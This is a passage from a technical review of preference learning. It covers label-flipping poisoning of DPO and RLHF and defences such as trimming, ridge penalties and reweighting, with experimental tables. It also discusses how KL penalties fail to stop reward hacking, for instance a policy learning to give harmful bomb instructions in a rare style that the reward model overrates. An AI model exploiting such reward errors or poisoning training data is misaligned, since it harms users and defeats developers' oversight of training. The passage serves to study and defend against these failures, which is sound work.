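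Yang and colleagues split the resulting error into two parts. Clean bias is the error that the defence would cause even if every label were correct, and surviving attack is the effect of flips among the pairs that remain. If an attacker flips at most K of N labels, the average gradient after trimming is wrong by at most

clean bias + Kδ/(N − K),

where δ is the largest possible effect of a flip among the remaining pairs. As with the earlier ceiling on poisoning, dividing this total by the curvature of the remaining data bounds the distance from the clean solution.

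The theorem guarantees stability but doesn't show that trimming helps. If S is the sum of the K largest possible effects, K flips can shift the undefended gradient by at most S/N. Yang and colleagues' general bound on the clean bias alone is (S + Kδ)/N, which already exceeds S/N. Trimming gives a better guarantee only if the actual clean bias is well below that bound.

Adding a ridge penalty that pulls the weights towards the starting model gives the bound

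(Δ + λR)/(m + λ),

where Δ is the gradient error from before, m is the curvature, and R is the furthest that training can move the weights from their starting point. This is a weighted average of Δ/m, the bound without the penalty, and R. But a developer who didn't train at all would also end up within R of the clean solution. So the penalised bound is never better than both the unpenalised one and the guarantee from leaving the model alone.

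The experiments are more informative. Yang and colleagues trained log-linear models on 160,000 comparisons from SHP with 30% of the labels flipped, which they describe as a severe stress test. The table gives the divergence between each model's answer probabilities and those of a model trained on clean labels, so lower is better. The defences were given the number of labels the attacker had flipped.

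| Training method | Random flips | Flips of the most different pairs | Flips aimed at a target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correction for a 30% flip rate | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Ridge | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming and ridge | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Downweighting | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Downweighting and ridge | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

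No method was best against all three kinds of flips. The correction for a known flip rate worked very well on random flips and worst of all on the targeted attack. This fits the calculation above, in which the correction makes each flip count 2.5 times as much at a flip rate of 30%. Trimming was excellent when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that trimming removes. The targeted attack spread its flips more widely, so trimming removed only 42% of them, along with nearly 28,000 correctly labelled pairs. The result was slightly worse than using no defence.

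Ridge accounts for most of the protection against the targeted attack, but its success is partly due to the choice of target. The target was the mirror image of the clean solution, with the starting model halfway between them. The weights of the clean solution and the target were 40.3 apart, so the starting model was about 20.2 from the clean solution. The model defended by trimming with ridge ended up 21.2 from the clean solution, slightly further than the untrained starting model.

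Yang and colleagues also ran smaller targeted attacks on three datasets, with 6,000 training comparisons from each. The divergences from these attacks cover only two answers per prompt, so they aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Ridge | Trimming | Trimming and ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
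| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

Ridge helped when the attacker flipped 30% of the labels, but at 5% it at least roughly doubled the error. Most of the successful attacks described earlier corrupted 5% of the comparisons or less, so a penalty this strong could add more error than it removes. A weaker penalty would add less error, but choosing its strength again requires some idea of how many labels are wrong.

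### What trimming throws away

The pairs whose flips would distort the estimate most are often the most informative. A flip shifts the gradient in proportion to the feature difference, but the pair's contribution to the curvature grows with the square of that difference. Suppose that in some direction 990 pairs differ by 0.1 and ten pairs differ by 2, and that the answers in every pair are evenly matched. The ten pairs are 1% of the data but supply 80% of the curvature. Removing them reduces the largest change a single flip can make to the estimated weight from 0.16 to 0.04, but more than doubles the weight's standard error, from 0.28 to 0.64.

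Trimming can even make a reward impossible to determine. In the example with 1,000 comparisons, the ten code pairs have the largest feature differences, so trimming ten pairs removes exactly the comparisons that determine the weight on code. Neither attackers nor honest annotators can then influence that weight, and the ill-conditioned problem becomes one without a unique solution. The stability theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the remaining pairs vary in every direction in which training moves the weights.

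The experiments also show this loss of information. With clean labels and a ridge penalty, removing the 48,000 pairs whose answers differed most left the model further from the clean solution than removing 48,000 pairs at random from those whose answers differed at all. The same was true with random flips. In a separate test with 20% targeted flips, the researchers used a clean model to choose the best of several values of K. For trimming without ridge, removing nothing was best in eight of nine runs.

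When there are few dangerous pairs, a developer could instead collect more labels for them. If nine more people judged each of the ten code pairs, the curvature for code would rise from 2.5 to 25, and one flipped label would move the weight by 0.04 instead of 0.4. This takes 90 extra labels but doesn't shrink the weight. It can't correct a bias that the new annotators share.

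## Does a stable reward mean stable behaviour in the trained model?

Extra labels and penalties on large weights help stabilise the inferred reward. A developer then trains a language model, usually called the policy, to score highly on that reward, and users see only the policy's answers. This training can magnify or reduce the effects of errors in the reward.

### Choosing the single best response

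The simplest second step is to give whichever response has the highest reward. If the best response leads every other by g, the choice stays the same as long as every reward is wrong by less than g/2. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that when two responses tie for first, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the choice. Rankings have the same discontinuity. Choosing at random among the tied responses doesn't remove it. If four responses tie, each has a 25% chance of being chosen, and the slightest increase in one response's reward raises its chance to 100%.

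The true reward changes much less than the behaviour. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than ε, the chosen response is at most 2ε worse than the best one, since the chosen response can be overrated by ε and the best one underrated by ε. A switch between tied responses matters mainly when they differ in something that the reward leaves out. Xu gives the example of a reward that depends only on the final answer to a problem. A sound derivation and a fabricated one then score the same if they reach the same answer, so a trivial change elsewhere in the reward could decide which of them users get.

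Xu also explains some observed failures as jumps of this kind. In one 2024 experiment, a model's performance rose by 9.4 points after RLHF, as judged by human evaluators, while its real performance fell by 1.8. This is good evidence that the reward was wrong, but weaker evidence of a discontinuity. Showing a discontinuity would require changing the reward in small steps and finding a sudden change in behaviour.

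### How the KL penalty limits the change

Recall that with the KL penalty, the exact solution of the RLHF objective is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where β is the penalty strength, written as τ in earlier sections, and Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all responses y.

Suppose every reward is wrong by at most ε. The factor e^(r/β) for any response then changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/β). So does Z(x), because each term in the sum changes by at most that factor. The log-probability of a response can therefore change by at most

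ε/β + ε/β = 2ε/β.

With ε = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the bound is 10, so a response can become about 22,000 times as likely. The worst case occurs when the reward overrates one rare response by 0.5 and underrates everything else by 0.5. A response that should have a probability of one in a million then gets about 2%, and one that should have one in ten thousand gets 69%.

The policy is therefore a continuous function of the reward for any β above zero, but it is ill-conditioned when β is small. Xu proves a similar result for training with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses. If we treat each response as a single choice, at most ε/(2β) of the probability moves between responses. The same bound holds with a KL penalty, because the starting model only adds a fixed term, ln π_ref, to r/β.

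This step can turn a small error of the kind described in earlier sections into a large one. In the example with 1,000 comparisons, one flipped label moved the weight on code by 0.4. With β = 0.1, that multiplies the odds of an answer with code over an otherwise identical answer without it by e⁴, or about 55. A model that would have included code half the time now includes it 98% of the time.

A larger β reduces the effect, and with β = 1 the same flip multiplies the odds by only 1.5. But a larger β also makes the policy respond less to real differences in quality. If one of two answers is better by 1 and the starting model gives both equally often, the policy gives the worse one 27% of the time when β is 1, and almost never when β is 0.1.

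Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt still has no effect, because the constant cancels against Z(x). The scale of the rewards does matter, since doubling them all has the same effect as halving β. An error in a feature also matters if answers to the same prompt differ on that feature, as the code example shows.

The choice of training prompts may also cause instability. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies this for linear rewards and assumes that the developer knows the true reward. If the prompts cover the features well enough, swapping one of n prompts has little effect, and the trained policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks roughly as 1/√n. More prompts can therefore reduce this instability, but they can't correct an error in the reward.

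### Which errors in the reward count

As with choosing the best response, the loss in quality is more stable than the behaviour. If every reward is wrong by at most ε, the trained policy's true reward minus its KL penalty is at most 2ε below the ideal policy's. So a policy can make a response 22,000 times too likely and still score at most 1 below the ideal policy on this measure.

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, give an exact expression for the loss. It equals β times the KL divergence of the trained policy from the ideal one. For small errors, this works out at about

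V/(2β),

where V is the variance of the reward's error over the trained policy's own answers to a prompt. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.1 and β is 0.1, the loss is about 0.05.

Comparisons don't directly measure this variance. The bounds in earlier sections mostly limit the error on pairs like those that annotators compared, and training moves the policy towards other answers. Training also favours answers whose rewards are overestimated. Suppose 1,000 responses are equally good and their fitted rewards have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The errors average about zero, but the response with the highest fitted reward is overrated by about 1.6. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) accounts for the move towards other answers in its theory by letting the learned reward shift as the policy changes.

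### When a low average error guarantees a good policy

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues examined this problem in a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2025. They measure a policy's regret on a scale from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. They call a distribution of training data safe if every reward model with a low enough average error on it leads to a policy with low regret. An error-regret mismatch occurs when a reward model has a low average error but leads to a policy with high regret.

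Their first result is that a small enough average error guarantees low regret if every possible response has some chance of appearing in the data. But the error has to be extremely small. The threshold they show is sufficient is proportional to the probability of the rarest response, and they prove that it can't be relaxed by more than a factor of √2. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million and the developer wants regret below 0.1, the average error has to be below about 0.00000007 of the reward's range, even in the most favourable case.

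For any fixed error tolerance, many distributions are unsafe. For example, a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb could give the explanation in many styles, including one from Fluri and colleagues that replaces every space with a cat emoji. Hardly any training data would contain that style, so a reward model could assign it a high reward with almost no increase in average error. A policy trained on this reward might then learn to answer that way.

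Collecting different data may only move the problem to another style. Suppose the tolerated average error is 1% of the reward's range, and there are at least 100 harmful styles that don't overlap. In any dataset, at least one of these styles makes up no more than 1% of the data, because their shares can't add up to more than 100%. Fluri and colleagues conclude that every data distribution is unsafe in such a case.

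Regularisation reduces the danger but also weakens the guarantee. When training penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model, a small enough average error guarantees only that the policy has lower regret than the starting model, and only if the starting model wasn't already optimal for the penalised objective. Fluri and colleagues also prove that RLHF with a KL penalty can still produce high regret when the starting model gives bad responses a low enough probability. They expect this condition to hold for language models, which give most possible responses a tiny probability.

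The formula for the policy shows why the penalty doesn't prevent this. Suppose a harmful response has a probability of one in a million under the starting model, and all other responses have equal rewards. To become half of the trained policy's answers, it needs a fitted reward higher than the others by

β · ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8β.

With β = 0.1, that is a lead of only 1.4. If the response's true reward is 3 below the others, the reward model has to overrate it by 4.4, which adds just 0.0000044 to the average error. In 100,000 comparisons of answers from the starting model, this response would appear 0.2 times on average, so there would probably be no label to correct the error. As a response gets rarer, the lead it needs grows only logarithmically, while its contribution to the average error shrinks in proportion to its probability.

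The bound of 2ε/β doesn't help here because it uses the largest error on any response, which is hard to infer from the average. If the errors have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore, there may be no useful limit on them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that KL regularization fails to mitigate such errors. Moving 1% of the policy's probability to a response that the starting model gives with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰ produces a KL divergence of only about 0.94. If the reward model overrates that response by a million, the average fitted reward rises by 10,000.

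These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model fits it, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Neural networks often give similar responses similar rewards, which could rule out many of the worst cases. Fluri and colleagues say it is not yet known how much of RLHF's practical problems come from the failures they analyse.

### Training signals that a small change would reverse

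In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) look for fragile rewards during training. In the algorithm they start from, the policy generates several answers to a prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error that flips the advantage's sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

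They ask how far the reward model would have to change to flip the sign. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, changing the weights by a vector δ changes answer j's advantage by δ · (hⱼ − h̄), where hⱼ is the answer's feature vector and h̄ is the group's average. The smallest change that can flip the sign of the advantage Aⱼ therefore has length

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖.

Ono and colleagues multiply each advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ, where ε is now the size of the weight change they want to guard against. Suppose ε is 0.02 and two answers both have an advantage of 0.5. If the first is a distance of 10 from the average features, Δ is 0.5/10 = 0.05 and the multiplier is 0.6. If the second is a distance of 40 away, Δ is 0.0125 and the multiplier is −0.6, so training makes that answer less likely even though the reward model favours it. They choose ε for each batch so that a set share of the answers,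 between 10% and 50%, gets a negative multiplier.

This calculation needs only the reward model's last layer and the policy's answers, so it adds almost no computing time. But it treats all directions in weight space as equally uncertain, even though the weight on code in the code example was about ten times as uncertain as the weight on length. Ono and colleagues show that replacing the distance with one based on the curvature matrix H would turn Δ into the advantage divided by its standard error. That requires the reward model's training data, which developers who use somebody else's reward model often don't have.

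In the experiments, a stronger model stood in for human judgement. It labelled the comparisons used to train a smaller reward model and later judged the trained policies. The table gives the percentage of the policies' answers that it preferred to a reference answer.

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
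| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

On the instruction task, ordinary training made both policies worse. As the smallest Pythia policy trained, the reward model's accuracy on that policy's answers fell towards 50%, which is no better than guessing. With reweighting, it stayed around 60%.

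The jump from 21% to 60% overstates what reweighting adds. At its best, the same policy reached 55.8% with ordinary training and 62.1% with reweighting. With ordinary training it then deteriorated, but a developer who stopped at the peak would have got most of the gain. Updating the reward model as the policy changed raised ordinary training to 57.6%, though in a single run. A version of reweighting that ignored the features reached 54.3%, so much of the benefit came from giving less weight to answers close to the group's average reward.

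Reweighting doesn't replace the KL penalty either. When Ono and colleagues reduced β from 0.01 to 0.001, answer quality collapsed with both methods. Their method also targets only sign errors, although they point out that a large error in one answer's reward can shift the group average and flip the signs of the others.

### An accurate reward can be a poor teacher

Developers usually judge a reward model by how accurately it orders pairs. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy isn't enough. If a reward model orders every pair correctly but gives nearly equal rewards to the answers the policy is likely to write, all the advantages are close to zero and training hardly changes the policy.

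They measure the spread by the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers to a prompt. Raising the average reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to this variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises the minimum time tenfold. In a simplified model where each answer has its own adjustable parameter, they prove that a perfectly accurate reward can improve the policy arbitrarily slowly, while one that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly can improve it quickly, provided it strongly favours one good answer.

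To test this, the researchers trained a Pythia policy with 2.8 billion parameters on several rewards, scaled to be comparable. An existing reward model served as the true reward. One reward ranked all answers in the same order as the true reward but had a variance of only 0.11. It improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did, including one with an accuracy of 66% on the policy's answers and a variance of 0.63. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), an imperfect reward model worked better than the true reward, whose variance was 0.26.

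After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. A combination of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only a few rewards, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlation isn't a general rule. Accuracy also matters more in longer training. With the imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

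The result of training also depends on the policy being trained. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models on four public reward models, different reward models worked best for different policies. If the developer instead has the policy write several answers, without training it, and picks the one with the highest reward, a perfectly accurate reward model is always best, because only the order of the rewards matters.

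Reinforcement learning depends on the sizes of reward gaps, which comparisons determine less reliably than the order of the rewards. Random label flips and ridge penalties shrink the gaps, so they can slow training even when they leave every pair in the right order. Multiplying the rewards by a constant would restore their average spread but also weaken the KL penalty and magnify errors in the rewards.

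### Does DPO avoid the second step?

DPO has no separate reward to optimise, but its exact solution is just as sensitive to a flipped label. Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so it does not search for answers that a reward model overrates. But those pairs leave the probabilities of other answers poorly determined, and Shi and colleagues cite earlier work finding that DPO can come to favour answers unlike any in its data.

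Shi and colleagues find that, with unlimited data and perfect optimization, whether RLHF or DPO does better depends on what the reward model and the policy can represent. Both methods reach the ideal policy if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the ideal policy. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better, because it learns the true reward and can then find the best policy the model can represent. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage. If both are too limited, either method can do better.

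RLHF can do better than DPO when data is limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only k of d features affect part of the reward. With n comparisons, a reward model that exploits this has an error of the order of √(k ln d/n), while DPO's error is at least of the order of d/n. They conclude that DPO needs more data, but d/n shrinks faster than √(k ln d/n) as n grows. With 4,096 features of which 10 matter, and ignoring constants, the two expressions are equal at about 200,000 comparisons. A slower method of fitting the reward has an error of the order of k ln d/n, which in this example is about 50 times smaller than d/n for any n. Both ways of fitting the reward need to assume that few features matter, which the usual way doesn't do.

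Experiments don't settle the question. Shi and colleagues trained models with 774 million parameters on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons and found that a separate reward model learned more from the same data than DPO's implicit reward did. In Ono and colleagues' summary task with the smallest Pythia policy, DPO scored 52.3% at its best and 49.2% at the end of training, while ordinary RLHF reached 55.8% but ended at 21.0%. DPO was therefore more stable during training, but models trained with a separate reward model were harder to corrupt in the poisoning experiments.
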